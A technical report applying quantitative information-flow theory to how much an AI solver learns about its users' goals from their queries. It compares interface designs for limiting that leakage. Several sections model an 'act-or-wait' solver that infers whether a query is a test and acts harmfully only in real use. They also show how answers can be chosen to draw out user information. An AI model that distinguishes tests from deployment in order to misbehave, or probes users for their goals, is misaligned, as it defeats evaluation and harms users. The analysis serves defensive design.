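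The leak about the client is smaller than the channel's min-capacity, which is 1 bit. Alvim and colleagues proved in 2014 that leakage about a correlated fact, called *Dalenius leakage*, cannot exceed the channel's capacity, whatever the correlation.

The proof treats a guess about the client as an action whose value depends on the goal. For example, the guess "city" is right with probability 0.9 if the goal is transit or evacuation planning and 0.1 otherwise. These probabilities form one row of a gain function, and those for "not a city" form another. The sum of the column maxima bounds the ratio for every non-negative gain function, including this one. The same method works for guesses about the client's budget, postcode or anything else.

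Alvim and colleagues prove a corresponding limit on the difference. With four equally likely goals, one query can raise the chance of guessing any correlated fact by at most 5/16, or 31 percentage points. The client's rise of 20 points is within this limit. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, this limit is more useful than the 1-bit limit because it keeps the solver's chance at or below 81 percent, while the 1-bit limit allows it to double from 50 percent to certainty. For an unlikely guess, the 1-bit limit is more useful. If the solver has a one in a thousand chance of naming the exact client, a query can raise it to at most two in a thousand on average.

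The figure of 31 points depends on how common each goal is. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives a cruder limit that doesn't depend on this. The rise is at most 1 minus the reciprocal of the sum of the column maxima, which here is 50 points. The paper also shows that the 1-bit limit still holds if the solver sees the query before choosing which fact to guess.

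Mestel showed that the upper limit in the 2014 theorem is exact. Some correlated secret always leaks an amount arbitrarily close to the capacity, so the largest possible Dalenius leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the column maxima over every query that can occur. His proof divides the users into 2^n equally likely groups so that nearly every group has a single goal. The few groups that contain two goals matter less as n grows. Because the groups are equally likely, no guess about a user's group is better than another before the solver sees a query.

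For example, when 70 percent of users are planning transit, one query raises the solver's chance of naming the goal only from 70 to 77.5 percent, a leak of 0.15 bits. Now suppose there are ten equally active clients, of which seven always plan transit and the other three each have one of the remaining goals. A solver that knows which client has which goal can name the client 10 percent of the time before a query and 20 percent of the time after it, a leak of 1 bit, which is the most the channel allows. The uneven prior keeps the leak about the goal small, but it doesn't limit the leak about the client's identity.

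Issa and colleagues had already proved the same formula for finite lists of secrets and queries, and Mestel's version also covers infinite lists. The proof by Issa and colleagues splits the more common values of the secret into pieces about as rare as the rarest value. They point out that the prior matters only in determining which values are possible. If nobody ever laid out chips, the analyst could delete that row, and the limit would fall from 1 bit to 0.58 bits.

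In *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*, Bordenabe and Smith prove that guessing arbitrary correlated secrets is equivalent to having an arbitrary gain function. So an analyst who finds gain functions artificial can instead imagine a solver making one guess about some fact correlated with the goal.

### What the solver already knows

A solver reaches these figures only if it knows how clients relate to goals. If it knows that there are ten clients but not which of them plan transit, its chance of naming the client stays at 10 percent and the leak is zero. The leak also depends on how strongly clients and goals are actually correlated. If 70 percent of transit and evacuation clients were cities, and 30 percent of the other clients were, even a fully informed solver would correctly guess whether the client is a city only 60 percent of the time. If all the transit and evacuation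 clients were cities and none of the others were, it would guess correctly 75 percent of the time, a leak of 0.58 bits.

Keeping the solver ignorant of people therefore reduces what it learns about its clients in practice, but the limit stays at 1 bit. The limit is more reliable than the solver's ignorance because it also covers correlations that nobody has discovered yet. If a later version of the solver knows which organisations build what, it will learn more about the client from the same query, but still no more than 1 bit.

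### Leaks between parts of a larger system

Bordenabe and colleagues study the same effect in programs and call it *collateral leakage*. In their example, a password is A, B or C with equal probability. One user, Lax, picks a new password at random and may pick the old one again. The other, Strict, has to pick a different letter. Someone looking over the user's shoulder then sees one letter that is not the new password.

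If the new password is the only secret, the two users are equally secure, because in both cases the onlooker can rule out one letter and the other two are equally likely. But suppose both users still use their old password for another account. The letter the onlooker sees is Strict's old password half the time, so the chance of guessing that password rises from 1/3 to 1/2. For Lax, the chance stays at 1/3. The program that changes the password never touches the other account, so testing only that program would show no difference between the two policies.

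Users who move from one project to another can leak information in the same way. Suppose an agency chooses each new project's goal at random from the three goals that the previous project didn't have. A single query from the new project then raises the solver's chance of naming the previous goal from 25 to 31 percent, a leak of 0.32 bits. If the agency chose at random from all four goals each time, the query would leak nothing about the previous goal.

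Bordenabe and colleagues give a limit for such cases by treating the change itself as a channel from the old state to the new one. A later output can't reveal more about the old state than the capacity of the change or the capacity of the output's own channel, whichever is smaller. For the agency, the change has a capacity of 0.42 bits and the query has a capacity of 1 bit, so the limit is 0.42 bits.

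The same theory has been applied to encryption keys, because researchers had discovered that some apparently unrelated keys shared prime numbers, so a leak from one could expose another. One example is a program that raises a number to a secret power by repeatedly dividing the power by a small number. An observer can tell each time whether the division is exact. If the program always divides by 2, the observer learns all 8 bits of an 8-bit key. If it chooses at random among 2, 3 and 5, the min-capacity is 3.51 bits. That figure also limits the leak about any other key correlated with the first, even if nobody knows how the two are related.

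### When the client affects the query directly

All these limits assume that the correlated fact affects the query only through the modelled secret. If that secret is the goal, the assumption requires a city and a company with the same goal to send the same mix of problems. Real clients probably don't, because they differ in how they write, what software they use and when they work.

Suppose sixteen organisations are equally likely to be the client, all have the same mix of goals, and each uses its own file format. The solver sees the format and the kind of problem. Adding the formats to the channel table for goals still gives a min-capacity of 1 bit, because the format doesn't depend on the goal. But the solver can name the client every time instead of one time in sixteen, a leak of 4 bits. The trick with odd and even numbers of stops also breaks the assumption, because the hint links the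 client to the query, not to the goal. Background knowledge leaves the limit unchanged only if it concerns how clients relate to goals.

Timing can be just as revealing. Issa and colleagues describe a common program for logging in to remote computers, which sends each keystroke as soon as the user types it. The gap between typing "k" and "a" is much shorter than the gap between "9" and "k", and researchers have used such gaps to cut by a factor of at least 250 the number of passwords an attacker must search. A solver that received problems as people typed them could learn about the typist from these gaps, even if the finished text were the same for everyone.

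The analyst can fix the calculation by adding the client to the secret, so that each row of the table stands for a goal and a client together. For the sixteen organisations, this gives the correct min-capacity of 5 bits. But the fix works only for influences that somebody has thought of. The problems might also depend on the writer's native language or tiredness.

A safer choice is to treat everything the user submits as the secret, as Issa and colleagues do with the original keystroke timings. Facts about the user can then reach the solver only through the submission, so the assumption holds automatically and the channel is the interface's own processing. An interface that passes on only the kind of problem has three possible outputs, so one query leaks at most 1.58 bits about anything, including the goal, the client and the writer's native language. If it also passes on the sixteen file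 formats, there are 48 outputs and the limit is 5.6 bits. These limits are looser than the 1 and 5 bits from the detailed tables, but the analyst can calculate them without knowing anything about the users.

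## Comparing two interface designs by how much they leak

A designer can't always choose between two interfaces by comparing their min-capacities, because the one with the lower min-capacity may still reveal more about what users most want to hide. A stricter test is whether someone who had only the first design's output could produce the second's. If so, the second design *refines* the first and never leaks more, whatever the prior and whatever the solver values.

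For example, suppose design B sends the solver the kind of problem and its file format, and design A sends only the kind. Anyone with B's output can delete the format and get A's output, so A refines B. In general, A refines B if there is a table R, giving the probability of each output of A for each output of B, such that

P(a | goal) = Σ P(b | goal) × R(a | b)

The sum runs over B's outputs. In matrix notation this is A = BR. The processing can be random, as when an interface adds noise to a number, but R must be the same for every goal.

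*Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) uses "refines" in the opposite direction, so that the leakier channel refines the safer one. Américo and colleagues and most later papers use it as this report does.

### Why processing cannot add to a leak

A solver that sees B's output could apply R itself and then do whatever it would have done with A's output. So it can gain at least as much from B as from A. This is the data-processing inequality for g-leakage.

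To prove it, McIver and colleagues write the solver's behaviour as a table S that gives the probability of each action for each output. The posterior g-vulnerability of A is the largest value, over all such tables, of

Σ P(goal) × (AS)(action | goal) × g(action, goal)

Let S be any behaviour for a solver that sees A. Because A = BR, the product AS equals B(RS), and RS is a possible behaviour for a solver that sees B. The best behaviour for B therefore gains at least as much as the best for A. Unlike the bound from the column maxima, this argument also works for negative gains, so it covers the act-or-wait solver.

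### Two ways to merge problems

In the four-goal example, suppose design 1 presents routing and scheduling problems in one common form, so that the solver can't tell them apart. Design 2 does the same for routing and placement problems. Adding the merged columns of the original channel gives both tables:

| Goal | Design 1: routing or scheduling | Design 1: placement | Design 2: routing or placement | Design 2: scheduling |
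|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit planning | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Chip layout | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Evacuation planning | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Testing the solver | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both designs refine the original interface, which has a min-capacity of 1 bit. The column maxima add up to 1.75 for design 1 and 1.5 for design 2, so their min-capacities are 0.81 and 0.58 bits, which makes design 2 safer by that measure.

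But design 2 does not refine design 1. To produce design 2 from design 1, a program would have to turn "routing or scheduling" into "routing or placement" with some probability r. Transit planners always send "routing or scheduling" under design 1, so their row requires r = 3/4. The row for evacuation planners requires r = 1/2, and r can't be both. Design 1 doesn't refine design 2 either. Evacuation planning and testing have identical rows in design 2, so their rows would stay identical after any processing, but they differ in design 1.

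For larger tables, an analyst can answer the same question with linear programming software, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exist. The unknowns are the entries of R, which must not be negative. Each row of R must add up to 1, and BR must equal A. If each design has 1,024 possible queries, there are about a million unknowns.

The next table shows a solver's expected gain with no query and with one query through each interface, when the four goals are equally likely.

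| What earns a gain | No query | Original interface | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the goal in one try | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Naming it in two tries | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Saying whether the user is moving people | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Telling transit from evacuation planning | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Telling evacuation planning from testing | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
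| Acting only in real use, with a cost of 4 if caught | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 |

In the fourth row, the solver must answer "transit" or "evacuation", and it gains 1 if the answer is right and nothing if the user has some other goal. Design 2 leaks 0.32 bits on this question, as much as the original interface, while design 1 leaks nothing. Design 1 is therefore better for an agency that mainly wants to hide an evacuation plan among ordinary transit work, despite its higher capacity.

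Design 1 also does better in the last row. Under design 1, the probability of a test stays at 1/4 whichever form the solver receives, so the act-or-wait solver always waits. Under design 2, receiving the common form lowers that probability to 2/11, just below 1/5, the point at which acting becomes better than waiting.

Refinement limits the solver's gain, but it may not limit the harm the solver does. Design 2 halves the act-or-wait solver's gain compared with the original interface, because the solver fails half of its tests instead of a quarter. But the solver also acts whenever it receives the common form, which three quarters of real users send, while under the original interface it acted against only half of them. If each act does serious damage before anyone responds to a failed test, the refined interface is worse for the users.

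There is also no useful compromise that is at least as safe as both designs for every purpose. Any design that refines design 1 must give transit and evacuation planning the same row, and any that refines design 2 must give evacuation planning and testing the same row. Solving the equations for a design that refines both gives four identical rows, so such a design reveals nothing about the goal. More generally, the lecture slides *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014) note that refinement does not form a lattice, an ordering in which any two items have a single best compromise.

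### The Coriaceous Theorem

The Coriaceous Theorem shows that if design 2 does not refine design 1, then design 2 leaks more than design 1 for some prior and some gain function. Together with the data-processing inequality, this means that design 2 is a processed version of design 1 exactly when it never leaks more than design 1, for any prior and gain function.

Researchers had already proved a version of this for deterministic systems, where the secret determines the output. Such a system only sorts secrets into groups, as a form asking for country of birth does. A form that also asks Americans for their state splits one group further, and it leaks at least as much about everybody. For systems that involve chance, Alvim and colleagues conjectured the theorem in 2012 and proved some special cases. McIver and colleagues proved the full theorem in 2014.

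The proof treats each table as a point in space, so a table with four goals and two outputs is a point with eight coordinates, one for each entry. The two-output tables that some R could produce from design 1 form a region without dents or holes, because a random choice between two ways of processing an output is itself a way of processing it. Design 2 lies outside this region, so a flat surface can separate the two. The direction perpendicular to the surface is a list of eight numbers, one for each pair of a goal and an output. Treating each output of design 2 as an action makes this list a gain function under which design 2 leaks more than design 1.

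In this example, every table made from design 1 has the same first-column entry for transit as for evacuation planning, so the difference is 0. In design 2, the difference is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, so the surface where the difference is 1/8 separates design 2 from those tables. The direction perpendicular to this surface has +1 for transit and −1 for evacuation in the first column, and 0 everywhere else. The corresponding solver can bet that the user is planning transit, winning 1 if so and losing 1 if the user is planning an evacuation, or it can decline to bet. With four equally likely goals, it expects to gain 1/16 from a query through design 2 and nothing from one through design 1. Adding a constant and rescaling puts these gains between 0 and 1 without changing which design leaks more.

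The construction always treats the goals as equally likely. An analyst can therefore compare designs without knowing how common each goal is, because any difference in leakage under some prior also appears under the uniform prior with a suitable gain function.

McIver and colleagues consider the objection that no real adversary would care about a gain function that comes out of a geometric argument. They reply that it is prudent to assume little about the adversary, and that in some cases the gain function rewards guessing a property of the secret. The first reply suits an AI solver, since its gain function is unknown. But the theorem doesn't establish how much more the first design leaks, and the difference might be too small to matter. The analyst still has to work it out for the uses that seem plausible.

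### Comparisons that look sufficient and are not

Checking one measure under every possible prior is not enough. McIver and colleagues show this with two small channels, here given as interfaces for three goals:

| Goal | A, form 1 | A, form 2 | B, form 1 | B, form 2 | B, form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit planning | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Evacuation planning | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
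| Chip layout | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A's min-entropy leakage never exceeds B's, whatever the prior. But A does not refine B, because a program that converted B's forms into A's would have to turn B's form 1 into A's form 1 with probability 13/12. Suppose the goals are equally likely and the solver only has to guess whether the user is laying out a chip. Without a query, it guesses no and is right 67 percent of the time. A query through B doesn't improve its accuracy, but a query through A raises it to 69 percent.

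Comparing the goals two at a time would also miss the problem. For any two of the three goals, some processing rule turns B's rows into A's, but no single rule does this for all three.

With only two possible secrets, however, the comparison is simple. Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025), in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*, study a form of differential privacy that describes protection by a curve instead of a single number. For each false-alarm rate, the curve gives the lowest miss rate that any statistical test could achieve. They prove that one two-secret channel refines another exactly when its curve is never below the other's.

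They also show that checking one family of gain functions is enough. Each function offers a choice between doing nothing and acting, where acting gains 1 under one secret and loses h under the other. The act-or-wait solver has this form, with h as its loss if caught. If the secret is whether a query is a test, an analyst can therefore compare two designs for every possible solver by treating tests and real use as equally likely and trying every value of h.

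If the three real goals are equally common, the curves for the running example include these points:

| Real users mistaken for tests | Tests missed, original interface | Tests missed, design 2 | Tests missed, design 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 50% |

With design 1, the solver does no better than random guessing at telling real users from testers, because real users as a group send each form as often as testers do. Design 1 therefore refines design 2 when the secret is whether the sender is a real user or a tester, but not when the secret is the user's goal.

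The result depends on the mix of real goals. If 70 percent of all users are planning transit and 10 percent have each of the other goals, real users send placement problems only 8 percent of the time, while testers send them 25 percent of the time. Under design 1, a placement problem then suggests a test, and neither design refines the other. Reducing the secret to a yes-or-no question makes designs easier to compare, but the guarantee then holds for any proportion of tests but for only one mix of real goals.

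Gonze and colleagues apply the same ordering to seven protocols for local differential privacy. Researchers usually fix the parameter ε and call the protocol with the most accurate statistics optimal. Some of the protocols called optimal are incomparable with others, or leak at least as much as another protocol for every adversary. Designs 1 and 2 present the same difficulty. Gonze and colleagues also note that refinement never increases the leakage from the single most revealing report.

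### Canonical forms, rounding and fixed order

An analyst can often establish refinement without using any probabilities. If a program receives only the original problem and uses nothing else about the user, its output refines the original interface, whatever that interface's table contains. This is more reliable than testing the equations on tables estimated from logs, where sampling error alone usually prevents an exact match.

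A *canonical form* is a standard way of writing a problem that replaces many equivalent ones. For a routing problem, the program might number the stops, drop the street names, convert the units and use one file format. A canonical form reduces the leak only if it merges versions that would have given the solver different posteriors about the user's goals. McIver and colleagues point out that the names of a channel's outputs don't affect leakage, so replacing "routing problem" with "type 1" doesn't help if the solver knows what "type 1" means. Merging two formats doesn't help either if users choose between them by tossing a coin, because the choice doesn't depend on their goals.

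Merging versions that give different posteriors always lowers Shannon leakage, provided that every goal has some chance of occurring, but it may not change other measures. Design 1, for example, lowers Shannon leakage from 0.52 to 0.41 bits but leaves the solver's chance of recognising that the user is moving people at 75 percent.

Rounding a parameter is also processing, so it never leaks more than the exact number. But coarser rounding can leak more than finer rounding. Rounded to the nearest ten, 149 and 150 stops both become 150. Rounded to the nearest hundred, they become 100 and 200, so a solver trying to tell whether a network has at least 150 stops learns more from the coarser figure. The designer can avoid this by applying the coarser rounding to the result of the finer rounding. Always rounding down also works, since the nearest hundred below a number depends only on the nearest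 ten below it. Either way, the solver works on a slightly different problem from the one the users have.

Sorting a batch into a fixed order removes whatever the original order revealed. Suppose transit planners send routes before timetables and evacuation planners send timetables before routes. Once the interface sorts each pair, the solver can't tell the two groups apart by order. A random shuffle protects exactly as well as sorting, because a solver could sort a shuffled batch or shuffle a sorted one. The sorting rule must use only the problems themselves, because sorting by urgency, as judged by someone who knows the project, can reveal something that the original order did not.

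Refinement also helps when an interface is too large to analyse directly. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) bounds the leakage of a huge channel using two simpler channels, one that it refines and one that refines it. For example, an interface might choose a template based on the user's text, fill in rounded numbers and then reword the result using a fixed program. The analyst need not list every wording, because the interface can't leak more than the template and rounded numbers alone.

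### Rewriting that depends on the goal

The guarantee fails if the rewriting uses information about the users that isn't in the original problem. Suppose the operators of the four-goal interface decide that only evacuation planning is sensitive, so they put evacuation planners' problems into a blank common form and leave everyone else's unchanged. The solver can then identify evacuation planners with certainty from the blank form. The column maxima sum to 3 instead of 2, and the solver's chance of guessing a user's goal correctly rises from 50 to 75 percent. A program that sees only the problem can't do this, because it would have to treat the same routing problem differently for different users.

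The same can happen less visibly. A human assistant who rewrites problems for clarity may remember what the project is for, and a language model doing the rewriting may have read the user's earlier messages. The designer should therefore check everything the rewriter receives. If the rewriter also sees earlier problems in the stream, its output is still a processed version of the whole stream, but may leak more than the current problem alone.

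Users may also change what they submit in response to the interface. For example, if a canonical form removes a deadline that evacuation planners need, they may put it in another field. The probabilities in the original table then no longer describe what they send, so the comparison has to be redone with a new table.

Américo and colleagues show that refining one component of a system, by replacing it with a more secure one, can increase the total leak. Suppose users are equally likely to want a bus network or a flood barrier, and an interface passes each problem through one of two rewriters at random, without indicating which. The first rewriter labels bus problems X and barrier problems Y, and the second does the reverse. Either rewriter alone would reveal the goal, but together they reveal nothing, because each label is equally likely for both goals. Now suppose the second rewriter is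 replaced with one that uses the first one's labels but makes a mistake one time in ten. The new rewriter refines the old one, yet the solver can now name the goal 95 percent of the time.

Fernandes and colleagues explain that the effect of such hidden choices depends on the exact outputs of both components, which the privacy curves do not include. If the solver can tell which rewriter handled the problem, a safer component always gives a system that is at least as safe. Otherwise, the designer has to compare the complete interfaces.

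All these results assume an ideal observer, so processing can still help a real solver by doing work the solver could not have done itself.

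## Adding up leakage over a stream of queries

The limits so far cover one query, but people working on a project send many. If the user keeps the same goal and the solver remembers earlier queries, its posterior over that goal after one query becomes its prior for the next. Small leaks can then add up, and queries that each leak nothing when measured alone can leak something together.

Suppose a user in the four-goal example sends two problems, drawn independently from the same channel. For each goal, the probability of a pair is the product of the two problems' entries in the channel table. A transit planner sends two routing problems with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The two orders of a mixed pair are equally likely for every goal, so the next table merges them and lists probabilities in sixteenths.

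| Goal | Two routing | Routing and placement | Routing and scheduling | Two placement | Placement and scheduling | Two scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit planning | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chip layout | 1 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Evacuation planning | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Testing the solver | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The column maxima add up to 40/16 = 2.5, so the min-capacity of two queries is log2(2.5), or about 1.32 bits. If the goals are equally likely, the solver names the right one 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent after one query. The second query adds only 0.32 bits because the solver already learned much of what it reveals from the first. Shannon leakage also grows less with the second query, rising from 0.52 to 0.85 bits.

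The solver's guess about whether the user is testing it does not improve after one query, but after two it is right 81.25 percent of the time instead of 75. Only testers ever send both a placement and a scheduling problem, and a quarter of them do so within two queries, so the solver can identify one user in sixteen as a tester with certainty. Measuring this leak separately for each query and adding the results would give zero.

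The act-or-wait solver, with a penalty of 4 for being caught, also does better, with its expected gain rising from 1/8 to 15/64. It now acts after two routing problems or two placement problems. It acts against 48 percent of real users, about as many as before, but is caught in only one test in eight instead of one in four.

### Capacities add at most

Leakage for a particular goal or gain function can't safely be added up, but min-capacity can. When two queries are independent once the goal is known, the column maxima for pairs satisfy

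Σ max [P(q1 | goal) × P(q2 | goal)] ≤ Σ max P(q1 | goal) × Σ max P(q2 | goal)

because the largest product can't exceed the product of the largest factors. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a sum of two capacities. In the example this limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, against a true value of 1.32.

The limit is exact when the queries come from two unrelated users. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* distinguishes this case, where each channel has its own secret, from the case where one secret passes through both channels. With two users, the secret is a pair of goals. The row for each query can be chosen independently, so the column maxima add up to exactly 4, and the solver's chance of naming both goals rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The paper's example of a shared secret is Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it through other users. In a mobile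 network the routes keep breaking, so the same sender has to run the protocol again, and each run leaks a little more about who the sender is.

Users rarely choose their second problem without looking at the answer to the first, so the proof needs to cover that case too. The probability of a whole exchange is

P(q1 | goal) × P(answer | q1) × P(q2 | goal, q1, answer)

The solver can base its answer only on what it has seen, so the middle factor is the same for every goal. Let K be the largest sum of column maxima that the table for any query can have, whatever came before it. For each first query and answer, the maxima for the second query add up to at most K. For each first query, the probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1, and the maxima for the first query add up to at most K, so the total is at most K². The same argument gives a bound of Kⁿ for n queries. The stream therefore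 leaks at most n × log2(K) bits, for any prior and any non-negative gain function.

K has to cover every possible history, because leaving the history out can hide a leak completely. Suppose a user first sends one of two network layouts, chosen by a coin toss. Transit planners then send the same layout again, and everyone else sends the other one. Whatever the user's goal, each problem is equally likely to be either layout, so a table for either problem alone has a capacity of zero. But anyone who sees both problems can tell whether the user is planning transit, which is a leak of up to one bit. The correct table for the second problem, given the first, has a capacity of one bit.

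Counting the kinds of query the interface allows avoids this problem. If each query can only be one of three kinds, it can carry at most 1.58 bits, whatever the history. But the total still grows quickly, and 21 such queries could carry the 33 bits needed to identify one person.

An exact calculation for a long stream would need one column for every possible sequence, and 20 queries of three kinds make about 3.5 billion sequences. The four-goal example needs only 231 columns for 20 queries, one for each combination of counts, because only the number of problems of each kind matters. When the order matters, or when each query has many possible values, an analyst may have to rely on bounds calculated from the separate channels.

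### What a long stream reveals

The sum of capacities keeps growing forever, but four equally likely goals hold only two bits. The actual leak approaches that figure and stops.

| Queries | Chance of naming the goal | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of saying correctly whether it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 bits | 75% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 1.32 bits | 81% |
| 3 | 70% | 1.48 bits | 87% |
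| 5 | 79% | 1.67 bits | 93% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.83 bits | 98.6% |
| 20 | 94% | 1.91 bits | 99.9% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 1.98 bits | over 99.9% |

Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini (2015), in *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks*, study an observer who watches n independent runs of a system with the same secret and then makes one guess. They show that in the long run the observer learns how often each output occurs, and so which row of the channel table applies, but can never separate two secrets whose rows are identical. With K distinct rows, the chance of guessing right can therefore rise by a factor of at most K. The four-goal channel has four distinct rows, so the limit is two bits. They also treat an observer who doesn't know the prior and picks the secret under which the observations are most likely. A solver that knows the table would therefore eventually learn the goal even if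 it didn't know how common each goal is.

The ranking of two interfaces can reverse in this limit. Designs 1 and 2, the two ways of merging problems, each leave three distinct rows, so under either design the solver ends up naming the goal correctly 75 percent of the time. For one query, design 1 hid tests better. But testers have their own row under design 1, so a long stream reveals them, and the act-or-wait solver's expected gain approaches 3/4. Under design 2, the solver can never tell a tester from an evacuation planner, so its expected gain levels off at 1/2.

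The reversal is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Design 1 refined design 2 only when the secret was whether the sender was a tester, which treats all real users as one group. Successive problems from a real user are independent given the user's goal, but not given only that the user is real, so the one-query result doesn't extend to a stream.

How fast the solver approaches the limit depends on the two rows that are hardest to tell apart. The usual measure is *Chernoff information*. For two rows P and Q it is

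−log2 of the smallest value of Σ P(query)^t × Q(query)^(1−t)

where t can be anything from 0 to 1. The sum is 1 if the rows are identical and 0 if they never produce the same query. For transit and evacuation planning the smallest value is about 0.966, at t = 0.49, which gives 0.05 bits. Over a long stream, each further query therefore multiplies the chance of confusing these two goals by roughly 0.966, and the chance halves about every 20 queries. In practice the solver would count the routing problems and guess transit if they made up more than 63 percent.

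The next hardest pair to tell apart is evacuation planning and testing, with 0.415 bits. That explains why the last column of the table converges so much faster than the second. Detecting whether the solver is being tested doesn't require separating transit from evacuation planning. *Quantitative information flow, with a view*, by Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, gives a general treatment of observers who want a property of the secret rather than the secret itself.

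*The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) proves that a large family of measures, including mutual information, min-entropy leakage and g-leakage, approach their limits at the same exponential rate, which is set by the smallest Chernoff information between rows.

The long-run limit gives real users little protection, because even a small difference between rows counts and two organisations with exactly the same mix of problems are probably rare. If a thousand organisations each have a slightly different mix, the limit is about ten bits, enough to identify any of them. How quickly leakage approaches the limit then matters more. If one user sends routing problems 50 percent of the time and another 51 percent, and their other problems are alike, the solver needs about 14,000 queries to halve its chance of confusing them. A cap on the number of queries linked to one user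 can therefore hide small differences, but not large ones.

### How many queries the solver needs

A designer who wants to set such a limit needs to know how many queries would bring the solver's error below some level. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, offer a simple formula for a related question, in which somebody sends queries to a language model to work out a hidden property of it. They claim that reaching an error probability of ε takes at least

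log2(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most mutual information, in bits, that one query can reveal about the property. They state the bound for any strategy, including one that chooses each query after reading the previous replies.

The bound is false. Suppose the hidden property is equally likely to be yes or no, and one query reveals it without error. Then I is one bit, and the formula requires at least ten queries for an error of one in a thousand, even though one query is enough for zero error.

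The mistake in Kaneko and Baldwin's proof is in the last step. Fano's inequality shows that the remaining uncertainty of an observer with error ε is at least H(secret) minus the bits leaked. They then note that this uncertainty is at most log2(1/ε), and conclude that the bits leaked must be at least log2(1/ε). These two bounds imply only that the bits leaked are at least H(secret) − log2(1/ε), which is much weaker and weakens further as ε shrinks. Applied directly to a yes-or-no secret with even odds, Fano's inequality requires 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For an error of one in a thousand this is 0.99 bits, which one noiseless query supplies.

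The formula also fails for noisy queries. If the only possible goals are transit and evacuation planning, and they are equally likely, one query from the four-goal channel reveals 0.049 bits. By the formula, reaching an error of 1 percent would then take at least 137 queries, but the error is already about 0.4 percent after 100.

For a secret with many possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a version that does follow from Fano's inequality. If K is the number of equally likely values, the solver needs at least ((1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1) / I queries. This bound always holds but can be far too low. For the four goals and an error of 1 percent, it gives a minimum of two queries, while the solver needs 61. When queries are noisy, the number needed does grow in proportion to log2(1/ε) once ε is small, but the divisor should be the Chernoff information between the two most similar rows. Mutual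 information measures how much a typical query shifts the solver's beliefs, and most of that shift may concern goals that were already easy to separate.

### Answers that steer the next question

So far we have assumed that the solver only observes queries. But its answers affect what people ask next, so it could choose answers that draw out more information about their goals.

For example, suppose the solver can reply to the first problem in two ways. It can return one plan, after which the user's next problem comes from the usual channel. Or it can return a cheap plan and a fast plan, and the user sends one of them back for more work. Suppose transit planners always send back the cheap plan, evacuation planners always send back the fast one, and everyone else is equally likely to send back either. The next table gives the solver's chance of guessing the goal correctly after the user's second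 message.

| First problem | After one plan | After two plans |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 57% | 71% |
| Placement | 87.5% | 75% |
| Scheduling | 50% | 60% |

A solver that always returns one plan identifies the user's goal correctly 62.5 percent of the time on average. Always offering two plans raises this to 69 percent. The best policy, which reaches 72 percent, is to offer two plans after a routing or scheduling problem and one after a placement problem. After a placement problem, the only goals left are chip layout and testing, and the user's choice between a cheap and a fast plan doesn't help distinguish them.

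Offering alternatives is often good service, and it leaks the same amount whether or not the solver intends to learn from it. Intent does affect which figure the analyst should report. If the solver's way of answering is fixed and known, the analyst can use the table for those answers. If the solver might choose its answers in order to learn, the analyst needs the figure for the policy that would leak the most.

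Köpf and Basin, in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks*, built an early model of this kind for attacks on cryptographic devices. The attacker repeatedly chooses an input, observes something such as how long the device takes, and uses the result to choose the next input. The model represents the attacker's plan as a tree, with a choice at each node and a branch for each possible observation. Because the devices are deterministic, each observation rules out the keys that could not have produced it, so the plan divides the keys into ever smaller groups. Köpf and Basin can therefore calculate how uncertain the attacker remains after any number of interactions. For a solver, the choices in the tree are its answers and the branches are the problems it receives next.

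Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, extend the model to systems that involve chance, and ask how much an attacker gains by adapting. The gain is sometimes very large. In one of their examples, one of N envelopes contains a secret bit, and every other envelope contains a note saying which one it is. An attacker who reads the notes needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who has to fix a list in advance may have to open N − 1.

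But they also prove a limit on this gap. An adaptive plan with l steps that uses m different actions does no better than a fixed list that repeats each of those actions l times, which takes m × l steps. The fixed list collects every reply the adaptive plan could have, and the order of the replies doesn't affect the final posterior. When the system is deterministic, repeating an action adds no information, so m steps are enough. In another example, an attacker tries to find a patient among ten records in a hospital database by asking for the patient's postcode, age or discharge date. One adaptive plan with two questions yields 2.45 bits, and a fixed list of all three yields 2.92.

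Boreale and Pampaloni conclude that for systems with a moderate number of actions it may be enough to analyse fixed lists. This doesn't transfer well to an AI solver. If the solver answers in free text, it has so many possible actions that a bound of m × l is too large to be useful. Their proof also assumes that each reply depends only on the secret and the current action, but a user remembers the whole conversation. For example, a user who has already accepted a plan will react differently to a second copy of it.

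To find the best adaptive plan, they use a Bellman equation, which breaks a decision with many steps into one step and everything after it:

best leak over l steps = max over actions [leak from this action + average best leak over the remaining l − 1 steps]

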